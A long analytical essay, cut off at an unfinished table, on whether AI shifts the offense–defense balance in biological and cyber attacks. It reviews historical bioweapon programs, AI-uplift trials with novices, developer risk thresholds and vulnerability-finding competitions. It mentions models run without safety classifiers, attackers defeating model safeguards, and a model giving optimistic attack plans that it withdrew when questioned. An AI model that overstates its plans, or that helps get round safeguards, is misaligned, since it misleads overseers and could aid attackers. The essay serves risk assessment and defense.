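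Institutions can shorten some of those stages. In War on the Rocks (2026), an RNA biologist whose laboratory helped design Moderna's vaccine attributes Operation Warp Speed, the US program to accelerate COVID-19 vaccines, to coordination between government and companies. The biologist, who co-founded an organization that promotes mRNA medicines, wants Congress to restore recently cut research funding and the Pentagon to prioritize mRNA biodefense manufacturing. An mRNA vaccine instructs the body's cells to make a harmless piece of the pathogen, so manufacturers can change the target without developing an entirely new production process. Even when a factory is ready to switch, the response still requires a design that works, evidence that it is safe, and people to deliver the doses.

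### One pathogen at a time, or one route at a time

A vaccine usually protects against one pathogen or a few close relatives. Turner counts more than 1,500 known human pathogens, and an unknown number of variants could be engineered. If each pathogen is a separate point on the attack surface, a government that prepares vaccines one by one leaves an attacker many unprotected points to choose from. Garfinkel and Dafoe call attacking such points "gap exploitation." This approach can't achieve defensive saturation, in which every gap is covered, because at one new vaccine a year the known pathogens alone would take more than 1,500 years.

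The figure of 1,500 exaggerates the problem, because few of those pathogens could cause a large epidemic. War on the Rocks' *How to Defend Against AI-Designed Viruses*, by a researcher who studies how natural viruses jump between species, argues that current AI tools can't invent novel viruses from scratch. The near-term risk therefore resembles that from natural pandemics, and the article concludes that a good defense depends mainly on being able to counter known viruses. This shortens the list of threats and makes it worthwhile to prepare for the worst of them, but the list can still change. The article says AI tools already let moderately skilled people alter existing viruses, including in ways that evade existing drugs. A defender could therefore lose protection it already has.

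There are far fewer routes of transmission than pathogens. Infections reach people mainly through the air, by contact, in food and water, or through insects and other animals. A good respirator is a pathogen-agnostic defense because it filters airborne particles regardless of which pathogen they carry. An attacker facing a population with good respirators and clean indoor air gains little by switching to another airborne pathogen. Because of the 1 − 1/*R* threshold, the defender doesn't have to block any route perfectly.

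Patel and colleagues asked whether physical equipment could protect the United States until effective drugs or vaccines arrived, considering a near-worst-case pathogen in each of three scenarios. For a fast-spreading airborne disease, they examined reusable respirators and air cleaning, and found the defense plausible with investments that a single government could make. Their main recommendation was to protect vital workers and their workplaces to keep essential services running, which would leave many other people exposed.

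Patel and colleagues also assumed a near-best-case response, with fast-moving bureaucracies and wide public compliance, so that they could assess whether the equipment was adequate separately from how people and organizations behave. The result supports the idea that saturation is physically possible for airborne disease, but it isn't evidence that a real government would buy enough respirators or that people would wear them.

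Their third scenario is harder because the airborne pathogen also multiplies and persists in the environment, so people could catch it even with no infected person nearby. The 1 − 1/*R* rule counts only infections from one person to another, so it no longer describes the whole danger. For this case, Patel and colleagues looked at filtered shelters and fully enclosed suits. They recommended building prototypes and answering basic questions about how well the equipment performs, so this defense is far from ready to deploy.

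### Agents that do not spread between people

If an agent can't pass from person to person, the release largely determines how many people are exposed. If a release exposes 100 people and the response is delayed by ten days, some may die because treatment often works best early, but the delay doesn't multiply the number of patients. To double the number of victims, an attacker generally has to release more of the agent or reach more people with it, so the harm again depends on the attacker's investment. *Infectious bacteria as biological warfare agents* lists person-to-person transmission among the factors that determine whether a release causes localized illness or a large crisis.

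A prepared health service has a better chance against an attack of this kind. Russell's *Biologic terrorism* (1997) discusses an economic analysis of three hypothetical biological attacks, which found that rapid medical intervention could greatly reduce deaths and costs. Russell cautions that such a response needs planning, preparation and training before the attack, and that reaching the level the analysis assumed would take a major national effort. Delay still matters, but the number of patients doesn't double every few days.

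The asymmetry Amodei describes therefore applies to only some biological attacks, and not to the best-known past cases. He observes that neither the 2001 anthrax attacks nor the Aum Shinrikyo cult's 1995 sarin nerve gas attack on the Tokyo subway involved a contagious agent, so such attacks are a poor guide to how well governments would contain a deliberate epidemic.

### How the comparison with cyberattack holds up

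Amodei worries less about cyberattacks than about biological attacks for two reasons. He thinks cyberattacks are much less likely to kill people on a large scale, and he sees at least some hope that defenders who invest properly can keep up with attackers who use AI. Only the second reason concerns the offense–defense balance.

Differences in how vaccines and software patches are distributed support his second reason. Some malicious programs also copy themselves from machine to machine, but a patch can travel over the same networks, and an extra copy costs almost nothing, unlike an extra dose of vaccine.

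*You don't understand the offense-defense balance pt 1*, an Effective Altruism Forum post that quotes Amodei's remarks, objects to treating the balance as a single thing. That objection fairly applies to the phrase "biology favors offense." The case for a large offensive advantage is strong when a contagious agent is already spreading and when the attacker doesn't care whom it harms, but weaker when the attacker wants to hit a particular army or city and spare everyone else.

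Biosecurity practitioners who play down the threat emphasize that second kind of attacker. In *To Forecast AI's Impact on Biosecurity, We Asked*, Olvera interviewed professionals with decades of laboratory experience, who described biological weapons as hard to make and poorly suited to most purposes. An attacker can't time or aim a spreading virus, and vaccinating its own people beforehand could reveal the plan. According to an annotated bibliography by the Center for Global Security Research (2026), Glenn Cross and Seth Carus also push back against alarm about state biological weapons programs.

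These objections concern who would attack and how often. They do not change how quickly an outbreak can outgrow the response. Olvera's practitioners partly rely on this point themselves, because the uncontrolled spread that defeats the response also makes the weapon useless to most attackers. An attacker who wants indiscriminate harm does not have that reason to hold back.

In later work, RAND (2026) proposed nine layers of protection against AI-enabled biological attack. Six aim to prevent a release by restricting access to dangerous tools and materials or looking for signs of misuse. The other three are early warning, attribution of attacks to their perpetrators, and rapid outbreak response. RAND values these three partly as deterrents. An attacker who expects a government to contain the outbreak quickly, or to trace it to its source, has less reason to start one.

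## How hard it is to make a biological weapon, with and without AI

An attacker must obtain a pathogen, produce it and release it in working condition before an outbreak can outgrow the response. Very few people have managed this, and the public has relied heavily on the difficulty for protection. Whether AI removes that difficulty depends on what stopped earlier attackers and whether an AI model can supply what they lacked.

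### What past attackers had and lacked

From the early 1970s until its collapse, the Soviet Union ran the largest known biological weapons program, in violation of a treaty it had recently signed. The program employed tens of thousands of people, many of them in a nominally civilian organization called Biopreparat. It produced usable weapons, and Western governments didn't learn its scale until a senior scientist defected in 1989. A state with enough money and staff can therefore solve the technical problems and keep the work hidden for years.

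Aum Shinrikyo, a Japanese cult, had laboratories, several trained scientists and far more money than most terrorist groups. Its biological attacks in the early 1990s are not known to have killed anyone. In 1993 it sprayed anthrax from a building it owned in Tokyo, but the strain was a harmless one used in vaccines. Amodei points out that Seiichi Endo, who had trained in virology at Kyoto University, tried to produce anthrax and Ebola for the cult but lacked the expertise and resources to succeed. (He calls Endo the cult's leader, but that was Shoko Asahara.) Aum worked in secret and gave responsibility to loyal members, so few outsiders could point out its mistakes.

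The 2001 anthrax letters killed five people and made 17 others ill. The FBI concluded that Bruce Ivins, a researcher at the US Army's biodefense institute, had sent them alone. He died in 2008 before any trial, and a National Research Council review later found that the scientific evidence could not by itself prove where the anthrax came from. If the FBI was right, one man with little money succeeded where a rich cult had failed. Ivins had decades of experience, and his job gave him a working laboratory and a legitimate reason to handle anthrax, so he would not have needed to build or hide an organization of his own.

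Less ambitious attacks have been easier to carry out. *How to solve AI biosecurity*, an Effective Altruism Forum post, includes a case study of the Rajneeshee sect, which contaminated restaurant food in Oregon in 1984. The attack sickened 751 people and killed none, and it failed in its aim of swinging a local election.

A group can also try to get help from a state. In *Finding the right balance against bioterrorism*, Clarke (1999), then the White House's counterterrorism coordinator, warned that state sponsors of terrorism might pass biological or chemical weapons to the groups they funded. No transfer of a biological weapon has become public since. The record contains only a handful of cases and omits failed efforts that nobody discovered. Still, money explains the outcomes poorly, because Aum had plenty and the suspected sender of the letters needed almost none.

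### The tacit-knowledge argument

Sonia Ben Ouagrham-Gormley, a scholar of weapons proliferation, argues in *Barriers to Bioweapons* (2014) that much of what a laboratory needs is tacit knowledge, practical skill that people learn by doing and that written instructions don't convey. A published procedure may leave out how a healthy culture looks, or which small deviation ruins a batch, because its writers no longer notice that they know these things. The knowledge is also spread across teams, so recruiting one expert may bring in only part of it. Staff at one Soviet plant in Kazakhstan took years to reproduce a weapon that another site already made, even though they had the written procedures and help from experienced colleagues.

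In her account, organization can matter as much as skill. Managers who keep a program's teams separate to protect its secrecy also stop scientists from learning from one another's mistakes. An illicit group has to give up some of the openness that makes laboratories productive. An attack therefore depends largely on people and time, and cheaper equipment or DNA wouldn't make it much easier.

Critics reply that this barrier is wearing away. Commercial kits now replace procedures researchers once had to master by hand, and companies sell other steps as services, including making DNA to order. Whether they check orders first is a matter for policy. *Assessing the Impacts of Technology Maturity and Diffusion* (Del Castello and Willis, 2025) proposes tracking the change by having experts judge how mature each technology is and how far it lowers barriers for nonstate actors, and demonstrates the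 method on eight technologies.

In *The Myth of the "Tacit Knowledge" Barrier*, Jia, Bostock and Mak (2026) argue that the simplest route to misuse needs only foundational laboratory skills, and that biosecurity professionals risk relying too much on attackers' inexperience. They and their coauthors work at SecureBio, a biosecurity organization, and have about 60 years of combined laboratory experience.

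The two sides may partly be describing different projects. The Soviet plant was trying to manufacture a military weapon reliably and in bulk. An attacker who wanted to start an epidemic would need much less material, because a contagious agent multiplies in its victims, so some of the Soviet difficulties would not apply. Others would, but we can't tell how many from history, since no one is known to have caused an epidemic this way. We also can't tell from history how much a chatbot would help someone with no laboratory experience, which researchers tested directly in 2025.

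### The laboratory trial

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest public trial of AI assistance in a real laboratory. The trial randomly assigned 153 people with minimal laboratory experience to use either the internet alone (76 people) or the internet and leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI (77 people). The models ran without the classifiers that normally block dangerous biological requests. The trial's two funders, one of them an industry body for AI developers, advised on the design but had no authority over it.

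Participants worked alone in an equipped laboratory for up to 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks. Their five tasks together modeled building a virus from its genetic sequence, using a harmless virus common in gene therapy. Nobody taught them the techniques or told them which materials to choose. The main outcome was whether they completed all three core tasks, which were growing cells, assembling DNA and producing the virus.

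| Outcome | With AI | Internet only |
|---|---|---|
| Completed all three core tasks | 5.2% (4 of 77) | 6.6% (5 of 76) |
| Completed cell culture | 68.8% | 55.3% |
| Completed cell culture, among people who attended at least 35 sessions | 79.7% | 62.5% |

The difference on the main outcome could easily be due to chance. Only the cell-culture result among participants who attended regularly was statistically significant. The AI group also succeeded at cell culture about six days sooner, and a larger share of it reached 21 of the 22 steps the researchers tracked across four tasks.

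So few people finished that the trial could easily have missed a real effect. Before it began, Hong and colleagues assumed that 18.8 percent of the internet group and 40.4 percent of the AI group would complete the core tasks. At the success rates they saw, they had only about a 36 percent chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success.

In a pooled analysis of all five tasks, designed after the results were known, AI made success on a typical task an estimated 1.4 times as likely, with a 95 percent interval from 0.74 to 2.62. The data are therefore consistent with anything from a moderate reduction in the chance of success to somewhat more than a doubling. Gains on separate tasks could in principle compound over a long project, but the estimated effect of AI on finishing the core sequence was no higher, at 1.32 times.

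Nine of 153 novices, about 6 percent, completed all three core tasks in eight weeks without a teacher. More than half of the internet group managed cell culture, which was thought to depend on skills passed from mentor to student, and participants in both groups rated YouTube as their most helpful resource. This supports Jia and colleagues' view that some tacit knowledge is easier to acquire than commonly thought. But the organizers supplied the laboratory and materials, and participants did the tasks separately. An attacker would also have to obtain a laboratory and materials and combine the tasks into a complete project, all in secret.

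### Bad hands or bad advice

The trial gives a rough estimate of how much mid-2025 models helped novices with these tasks. It is weaker evidence about later models, and how much weaker depends on why the help was so modest. A more accurate model could remove the obstacle if the advice was wrong, but it would change little if novices had good advice and couldn't carry it out.

The pattern across tasks suggests that bad advice was at least part of the reason AI didn't help more. AI users did better at cell culture, which takes manual skill and a trained eye. They did no better at assembling DNA, which depended more on choosing the right sequences and reagents, and Hong and colleagues found that the models frequently got these wrong. Rodriguez, Mak and Admans reexamined the participants' transcripts with colleagues at SecureBio and RAND in *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* (2026).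 They also found frequent errors, including recommendations of the wrong DNA fragments and assembly method, and report that 2026 models give more accurate advice.

So the 2025 result is weak reassurance about the models available now. Nobody has published a comparable laboratory trial with a 2026 model, so we don't know whether novices using one would succeed. Hong and colleagues warn against treating their figures as a worst case, since both the models and people's skill at using them are changing.

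On computer-based tasks, the same generation of models helped much more. Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, gave 57 novices difficult biology questions and design problems, allowing up to 13 hours for some of them. Novices with AI were 4.16 times as accurate as those with only the internet (95 percent interval 2.63 to 6.87). On three of the four question sets with an expert baseline, they beat experts who had worked without AI. The models alone often did better than the novices using them, so the novices weren't getting the most out of them.

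Uplift is how much using AI increases a person's chance of completing a harmful task. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026), a review that compares the two results, concludes that uplift may be substantially greater for digital analysis than for physical laboratory work. This seems right for mid-2025, and it means that a plan or a test score is a poor substitute for a laboratory result.

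Most newer tests have been done on paper or in simulation. Reflection's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes a small trial in which novices used either the company's own model, Beam, or a rival, Kimi K3, to plan how to reconstruct a virus. The Beam group's plans scored lower. Because both groups had AI, the result is evidence about whether releasing Beam adds to the risk from Kimi K3, but not about how much either model adds to what novices could do with an internet search. Reflection says its laboratory trials are at an early stage.

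A model that could direct automated equipment might make the user's manual skill less important. *Biosecurity Evals in the GPT-6.2 System Card* (Turner, 2026) describes an early test in which OpenAI's model had to plan and run genetic modifications of three harmless organisms in a simulated laboratory. Real equipment and living cells can fail in ways a simulation leaves out.

### What the developers conclude

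Amodei's estimate is higher than the laboratory trial's. He writes that Anthropic's measurements as of mid-2025 showed models "perhaps doubling or tripling the likelihood of success" in several relevant areas. Hong and colleagues' interval for a typical task includes a doubling but not a tripling, though the two figures may not measure the same thing. In Anthropic's published planning trials of its Claude 4 models, participants had up to two days to write a plan for acquiring a biological weapon. Biodefense experts graded the plans, but participants didn't have to make them work.

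The company's later judgments use two thresholds. A model reaches CB-1 if it can significantly help people with basic technical training to make or obtain, and then deploy, a known chemical or biological weapon with catastrophic potential. It reaches CB-2 if it can replace the rare experts a well-resourced team would need to develop a new one.

Anthropic's *System Card* for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 (June 2026) treats the underlying model as having reached CB-1, while acknowledging that it is difficult to be fully confident either way. This classification is a decision to apply safeguards in case the model is dangerous, and doesn't show that novices can build weapons with it. Anthropic judges that the model falls short of CB-2 but calls this "much less clear" than for earlier models.

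The strongest evidence for CB-2 came from a defensive exercise. Six biologists with doctorates, each paired with an AI specialist, had 16 hours to design protection for a crop against a hypothetical engineered disease. Two of the three teams with a generalist biologist outperformed all three teams with a plant-disease specialist. Graders estimated that the work would have taken 40 to 95 working days without AI. This evidence is suggestive at best, because there were only three teams of each kind and none worked without AI. The exercise also shows that defenders gain from the same capability.

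In a separate trial, however, five three-person teams planned catastrophic attacks, and experts who tested the plans found critical gaps in every one. Reviewers found that the model tended to produce overcomplicated designs and optimistic plans that it withdrew when questioned. Anthropic could not check in a laboratory whether any of the biological designs would work.

On September 1, Anthropic reached the same two conclusions about Claude Mythos 5.1, though it held the CB-2 judgment "with some uncertainty." In its *Review of the CB Risk Determination in the Claude Mythos 5.1*, MCNAIR asks the company to develop new CB-2 tests with third parties, enlarge its human trials and commission independent assessments. These requests are reasonable because the developer is judging its own product, in some cases from a few teams' written work, and the public can do little to check the result.

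### Ability and motive

Amodei worries most about who gains the ability to make a biological weapon. He argues that causing destruction on a large scale takes both skill and the wish to do it, and that the two may be negatively correlated. Someone capable of releasing a plague probably has a doctorate, a promising career, a disciplined personality and a lot to lose. The "disturbed loner" who wants to kill strangers usually lacks the training and patience. AI could break this correlation by giving the loner a virologist's skills.

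AI could add more risk by enabling unskilled people than by improving the odds of people who are already skilled, as a hypothetical calculation shows. Suppose that one in a million of 100 million adults wants to cause mass death, which is 100 people. If one adult in 10,000 has the necessary skill and the two traits are unrelated, the expected number of people with both is 0.01, or lower if the traits are negatively correlated. If AI then enables one in 100 of those with the motive, the expected number rises to 1, at least a hundredfold increase. Doubling the success rate of the people who already had the skill would only double the risk.

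Many terrorists are fairly well educated, which seems to count against Amodei's argument. He replies that if an attack requires high ability, the people who succeed will have it, whatever the relationship between ability and motive among everyone else. He also acknowledges that violent people might not use the ability AI gives them, because a biological attack may infect the attacker, can't easily single out chosen victims, and could take months of patient work even with AI guidance. He considers this flimsy protection, because ideological groups do plan for months and one attacker with the right combination of traits would be enough.

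The argument depends on AI turning unskilled people into capable ones, and the evidence for that is still thin. In Hong and colleagues' study, the AI group completed the core tasks no more often than the internet group. Anthropic writes in the June system card that getting a model's best scientific work still takes substantial expertise in both science and AI. Filippa Lentzos, a biosecurity scholar at King's College London, argues that in organizations that already have laboratories and researchers, AI amplifies expertise without removing the need for it, as reported in Digi24's *Inteligența artificială, folosită în experimente cu virusuri periculoase*, a Romanian account of a Guardian article. If she is right, states and well-equipped groups gain first, and disturbed people acting alone gain later or not at all.

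Some people do have both motive and training, though. Digi24 also describes an alleged 2025 plot in India in which police suspected a doctor and others of using chatbots and AI search tools to learn about producing a deadly toxin. It isn't clear that the answers helped them.

### A different balance at each stage

GovAI's *Dual Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism* divides the risk into six quantities, including the number of actors with intent and resources, their technical and operational success rates, the chance of an epidemic and the number of deaths. Separating the stages makes it easier to see how the effect of AI uplift depends on which stage it improves. For example, an attacker who must get through four stages, with chances of success of 90, 90, 20 and 20 percent, has an overall chance of about 3.2 percent. An AI model that made the first two stages certain to succeed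 would raise the overall chance only to 4 percent, while one that raised a single hard stage from 20 to 60 percent would triple it to 9.7 percent.

In Anthropic's June trial of attack planning, teams reported the least help with acquisition and production, the same stages where Aum's efforts went wrong. This small piece of evidence fits the gap between the results of the laboratory and computer-based trials. An AI model may improve an attacker's plans without making the hardest part of the work much easier.

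An attacker must complete every essential stage before release, so a defender can stop the attack by blocking any one of them. Once a contagious agent is spreading, the defender loses this advantage and the balance can shift to the attacker. Even a modest increase in attackers' ability to make a weapon would be serious, because each additional release would force defenders to respond at the stage where they are weakest.

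## Why cyberattack has no single balance

Like the maker of a biological weapon, a computer intruder usually has to complete several stages, and a defender can stop the attack by blocking any one of them. But some attacks fit the common saying in computer security that an attacker needs to succeed only once, while a defender has to succeed every time.

Lohn reviewed the literature on cyber conflict and collected nine arguments for each side:

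| Arguments that defense has the advantage | Arguments that offense has the advantage |
|---|---|
| Defenders design the systems that attackers have to work in | One success is enough |
| Defenders can limit damage and recover | Attackers choose whom to strike |
| Defenders can watch their own networks | Attackers choose when to strike |
| Defenders can add computing power where they need it | Attackers choose their goals |
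| Attackers must get past every defense | Targets are easy to find |
| Defenders outnumber attackers | Defenders have to keep their systems running |
| Attacks take time to prepare | Defenders have more bureaucracy |
| Attacks risk retaliation and escalation | The same weakness recurs in many systems |
| Most attacks are illegal | Many systems depend on a few shared components |

Lohn asks how advances in AI might strengthen or weaken each argument but doesn't weigh the arguments against one another, so having nine on each side isn't evidence of an even balance. Some facts also support both sides. Defenders' high spending may suggest that offense has the advantage, but Lohn points out that it also creates a large market for better defenses. CSET, the Georgetown University center where he works, concludes in its summary of the review that AI won't make either offense or defense dominant in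 all cases, because attackers and defenders have too many different goals.

### One success, many layers

An attacker may have to get past a firewall, run a program without alerting the antivirus software, and then move data out unnoticed. Layering defenses this way is called defense in depth, and a mistake by the attacker at any layer can end the attempt. But an attacker who fails can often try again, and for many purposes one successful attack is enough.

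A hypothetical calculation shows how layered defenses and repeated attempts together affect an attacker's chance of success. Suppose a network has five layers and an attacker has a 50 percent chance of passing each one. A single campaign then has about a 3 percent chance of success, but the chance of at least one success in 20 independent campaigns is about 47 percent. Adding three more layers of the same quality would cut that to about 7.5 percent, though running 100 campaigns would raise it to about 32 percent.

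The slogan also depends on failure having no consequences for the attacker. Lohn notes that a failed attempt may reveal the attacker's methods or equipment. If each failure in the five-layer network carried a 20 percent chance that the defender would identify the attacker and shut it out for good, the attacker's chance of ever succeeding would be at most about 14 percent, however many campaigns it planned. Detecting failed attempts can therefore help the defender as much as adding layers. The benefit is smaller if many unconnected attackers are trying, because shutting out one doesn't stop the others.

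The slogan fits best when a system has only one layer of defense. Heartbleed, a flaw in OpenSSL, exposed many websites in this way because they let users reach their own information directly on servers that also held other people's information, so an attacker had little else to get past. It fits worst when the attacker wants lasting access. A spy who plans to read a ministry's email for years has to avoid detection every day and break in again after each expulsion. An attacker working to a deadline has a similar problem, because the defender can succeed just by delaying the intrusion until a crisis is over.

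### Choosing the target and controlling the ground

Attackers also choose whom to strike and when. A criminal gang can look for the hospital with the weakest defenses, or wait for the announcement of a flaw that many organizations haven't patched yet. This freedom is most useful to an attacker who doesn't care which victim pays, and much less useful to an army that needs the door locks of a particular building to fail during a raid. Lohn mentions a suggestion that Russia's cyberattacks during its 2022 invasion of Ukraine were limited because the attackers had too little time to prepare.

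Defenders decide what an attacker will find. They set access permissions, can keep a dangerous machine off the network, and can require a person to approve suspicious actions such as very large file transfers. They can also record most of what happens on their networks and analyze it on their own powerful computers. An intruder inside the network has to keep its computing and data transfers small enough to escape notice. This limit doesn't apply to work the intruder can do elsewhere, such as using its own machines to search open-source code for flaws.

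Many defenders don't use these advantages. Lohn quotes Rob Joyce, who once led the US National Security Agency's hacking team, saying that his team put in the time to know a network better than the people who designed and secured it. Attackers benefit from choosing their targets largely because some defenders use their control much better than others. If every hospital were equally well defended, an attacker would gain little by choosing among them.

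### Simple goals and poor management

Slayton accepts that complexity gives attackers an advantage, because the defender of a large system is unlikely to find every flaw first. But software makers can counteract this by checking for common errors before release, and their customers can help by continuing to scan for flaws and install updates. The defender also has full access to its own system, while the attacker has only a limited number of ways in.

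In her account, attackers do well mainly because they usually have simpler goals than defenders. Copying a database, for example, is simpler than keeping a whole company's systems open to customers and closed to thieves. The attacker's advantage shrinks as its goal becomes more complicated. Skill also matters for both attackers and defenders, because a more skilled organization can reach the same goal with fewer resources.

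If most organizations manage their computers badly, attackers do have an advantage over them. But if Slayton is right that bad management causes this advantage, defenders could reduce it without inventing anything new.

### What Stuxnet cost

In *What Is the Cyber Offense-Defense Balance?* (2017), Slayton tested her argument on Stuxnet, a self-copying program that the United States and Israel designed to sabotage Iran's uranium enrichment. The attackers probably spent hundreds of millions of dollars, while Iran probably spent only tens of millions on defense. The attack set Iran's nuclear program back by less than three months. Slayton repeated the main figures in a reply to a critic, *Author’s Response to Article Review 83* (2017).

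The largest expense was intelligence. To damage centrifuges covertly, the attackers needed to know how Iran's engineers ran them, including the pressure settings. Much of this was tacit knowledge, as in biological weapons work, so nobody could steal it from a computer. Getting it required human spies, who are expensive and take serious risks.

Slayton also estimates that each side valued the Iranian program at about $10 billion a year. At that rate, a delay of nearly three months would be worth up to $2.5 billion, several times what the attack probably cost. An attack can therefore cost more than the defense against it and still look worthwhile to the attacker. Slayton thinks Stuxnet strengthened Iran's resolve to enrich uranium and encouraged it to develop its own cyber capabilities, which may have reduced the gain.

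Valeriano (2017), in *Offending and Defending in Cyberspace*, objected that Stuxnet is "likely an outlier." The attack was enormous, and the target was a plant with no connection to outside networks, which made it cheap to protect. Slayton replied that the case is worth studying because many states want to cause physical damage through computers, and because scholars had already cited Stuxnet as evidence for both offensive and defensive advantage.

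Both points are fair, but one unusual case can't show how expensive physical sabotage generally is. Slayton mentions that Russia caused blackouts in Ukraine by attacking the electric grid in 2015 and 2016, and a blackout may require less specialized knowledge than secretly damaging centrifuges. She also calls her figures "retrospective order-of-magnitude estimates." If the true ratio was about ten to one, roughly threefold errors in opposite directions would make the two estimates about equal.

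Better numbers are hard to get. Valeriano thinks public reports of breaches and military exercises could show how often attacks succeed. Slayton doubts it, because victims hide many breaches and successful intruders rarely describe their failed attempts. She once asked an organizer of a National Security Agency exercise how many attempts a successful breach took. He said the organizers didn't collect that information and that the exercises weren't realistic enough to provide good data.

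### Theft, extortion and sabotage

An attacker who wants to steal data has little left to do after breaking into a network. In 2017, Chinese state hackers entered the credit reporting company Equifax through a known flaw in one old application. The company took 76 days to notice, and the hackers copied records on about 148 million Americans.

Extortion takes more steps, because the victim has to need the locked files badly enough to pay. WannaCry, a 2017 attack that the US government attributed to North Korea, encrypted files on hundreds of thousands of computers and caused more than $4 billion in losses. *Uplifted Attackers, Human Defenders* reports that victims sent only about $250,000 to the attackers' ransom address. Whether WannaCry succeeded depends on the attackers' motive, which remains unclear, because the attack caused great disruption but raised little money.

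An attacker's goal also determines which defenses work, so defenders have to consider more than whether someone can get in. Good backups let a company restore its files without paying for a key, but they don't prevent theft. Thieves and extortionists need little knowledge of the machinery, but acquiring that knowledge was the main obstacle for Stuxnet's designers. In *Cult of the Cyber Offensive*, Smythe likewise separates espionage and disruption from operations that degrade how well a system works, and argues that the skills needed for degradation favor the defender.

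### Organizations that were not worth attacking

*Uplifted Attackers, Human Defenders* divides defenders by how willing and able they are to improve. Leading-edge organizations, such as the largest technology companies, have strong security teams and can change their systems quickly. Trailing-edge organizations run old software, have few security staff and are slow to install patches. The paper cites UK government figures from 2025, in which only 32 percent of businesses had a policy of applying security updates within two weeks, 40 percent used two-factor authentication (a second proof of identity besides a password), and 19 percent had given staff any security training in the past year.

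Low spending on security can be reasonable, because skilled attackers are scarce, they risk arrest, and there are far more vulnerable organizations than they have time to attack. A manager who sees no damaging attack this year has little reason to ask for a larger security budget next year. Some of the harm from a breach falls on other people, such as customers whose personal details end up for sale, so a company may spend too little even if it judges its own risk correctly.

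Other organizations know the danger and still fail to act. Before Equifax was breached, an audit found eight problems with how it managed patches. The auditors recommended automated patching and an accurate inventory of its computers, but the company hadn't carried out these recommendations by the time the hackers got in. It had also split responsibility for security and daily operations between two executives whose teams communicated badly. The breach happened even though Equifax had a large technology department and had been warned by a major breach at a rival.

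AI can make more targets worth attacking by reducing the skilled labor an attack requires. Suppose an attack on a small clinic takes $20,000 of a hacker's time and has a 10 percent chance of yielding a $50,000 ransom. The expected return is $5,000, so the hacker leaves the clinic alone. If an AI agent can do the same work for $2,000, the attack becomes profitable. The clinic still has a 90 percent chance of withstanding any one attack, but the balance measured by cost has moved tenfold toward offense, and the clinic will now have to withstand attacks that nobody would have launched before.

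Being slightly better protected than others also helps less when attacks take little effort. A gang with time for only ten attacks picks the ten most promising targets, but it can try thousands if AI agents do most of the work. Organizations that wait for a breach before acting may then have to compete with everyone else for security experts and spend years modernizing old systems.

This August 2025 forecast assumes that criminals can get capable models or defeat the safeguards on them. The paper also considers whether damaging attacks have been rare because attackers hold back to avoid provoking governments. It argues that this restraint will weaken as more people become able to attack and as AI makes attackers harder to identify. That is plausible, but nobody knows how much of the past rarity came from restraint and how much from a shortage of labor.

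The same tools can help defenders. An AI system that kept an inventory might have found the application that Equifax forgot. Lohn suggests that if expert-level AI became widely available, small organizations could protect themselves about as well as the best-defended companies, and might even become harder targets because they have a smaller attack surface. *Uplifted Attackers, Human Defenders* is more pessimistic about the next few years, because each company has to fit new tools to its own systems and find staff to run them. The Irregular Warfare Initiative's *AI in Cyber Conflict* also expects attackers to have a temporary advantage while bureaucratic defenders catch up. Lohn's view is compatible with these forecasts if the attacks come before the benefits to small organizations.

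### How computing differs from biology

People built computer networks and can rebuild them. They can rewrite programs in languages that prevent common errors, prove mathematically that certain software is secure, or disconnect equipment that doesn't need a network. Nobody can redesign the human body like this, though people can redesign buildings to keep the air clean. In the long run, the ability to redesign computer systems may be the strongest reason to expect defenders to do better in computing than in biology. But much of the world still runs on old code, and some hardware flaws are difficult to patch.

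Patches can also spread much faster than vaccines, because copying them costs almost nothing, but organizations often waste this advantage. WannaCry hit organizations that had not installed a patch Microsoft released about two months earlier. After Heartbleed, customers had to wait weeks for makers of industrial equipment and other products to rebuild and test their software, and some makers had gone out of business and never did. Caution is sometimes justified, since a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike grounded flights in 2024. Even so, most of these delays come from how people organize the work, whereas vaccines are delayed by trials and manufacturing.

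Unlike deaths in an epidemic, damage to computers is often reversible, since an organization with clean backups can restore its files. But nobody can make stolen records secret again, and an attack on a hospital or power grid can injure people. Lohn warns that future cyberattacks may be worse than past ones, because the most capable states have largely held back during a period of relative peace. Recovery could also become harder if organizations remove manual controls and their staff forget how to work without computers.

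The fourth difference, who owns the defense, does not clearly favor computing. A well-run company can protect much of its own network without waiting for a national program, unlike most people facing a new pathogen. But a company can leave its customers exposed, and its own safety depends on suppliers it doesn't control. Cloud services can reduce some of this fragmentation because one provider can patch the software for every customer at once. Small organizations gain a skilled defender, but a single failure at the provider can affect all its customers.

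## Finding and repairing software flaws with the same AI

A cloud provider can patch a flaw for all its customers only after somebody has found it and written the repair. AI models now find many of these flaws, and attackers can run the same models on the same code. An attacker then has to turn the flaw into a working exploit, while a defender has to confirm that it is real, write a patch, test it, release it and get users to install it. Most of the defender's steps still depend on people.

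For a short time, the models were better suited to defense. In March 2026, Anthropic described Claude Opus 4.6 as far better at finding and fixing flaws than at exploiting them. The model succeeded only twice in several hundred attempts to exploit flaws it had found in the Firefox browser. A month later, Anthropic reported that a newer model, Mythos Preview, could sometimes turn a flaw into an exploit without human help.

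### Finding flaws and confirming them

DARPA, the US defense research agency, ran a competition called the AI Cyber Challenge. The organizers planted flaws in real open-source software, so they could count how many the AI systems missed. Seven teams entered automated systems in the August 2025 final, which covered 54 million lines of code. According to DARPA's *AI Cyber Challenge marks pivotal inflection point for cyber defense* (2025), the systems together found 54 of the 63 planted flaws, or 86 percent, up from 37 percent in the semifinal a year earlier. They also found 18 flaws that nobody had planted.

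Computing and model use cost $359,000 across the whole final, or about $5,000 for each of the 72 distinct flaws. That is modest for finding a serious flaw and often repairing it. DARPA also gives a much lower average of about $152 per task, but one flaw could account for several tasks. DARPA's *AIxCC Main Stage Presentation* explains that a task could be proving that a flaw exists, patching it or assessing a bug report.

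Google's Big Sleep is an AI agent that searches for vulnerabilities. In 2024 it found a flaw in SQLite, a widely used database, and developers fixed it before the affected code was officially released. In July 2025 Google said the agent had found another SQLite flaw that attackers were preparing to use. These cases show that defenders can find a flaw before attackers use it, but they don't show how often the agent misses flaws or raises false alarms.

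The largest set of published results comes from Mythos Preview, which Anthropic used to scan more than 1,000 open-source projects. For the serious flaws among its 23,019 finds, those of high or critical severity, Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) gives these figures as of May 22:

| Stage | Number of flaws |
|---|---|
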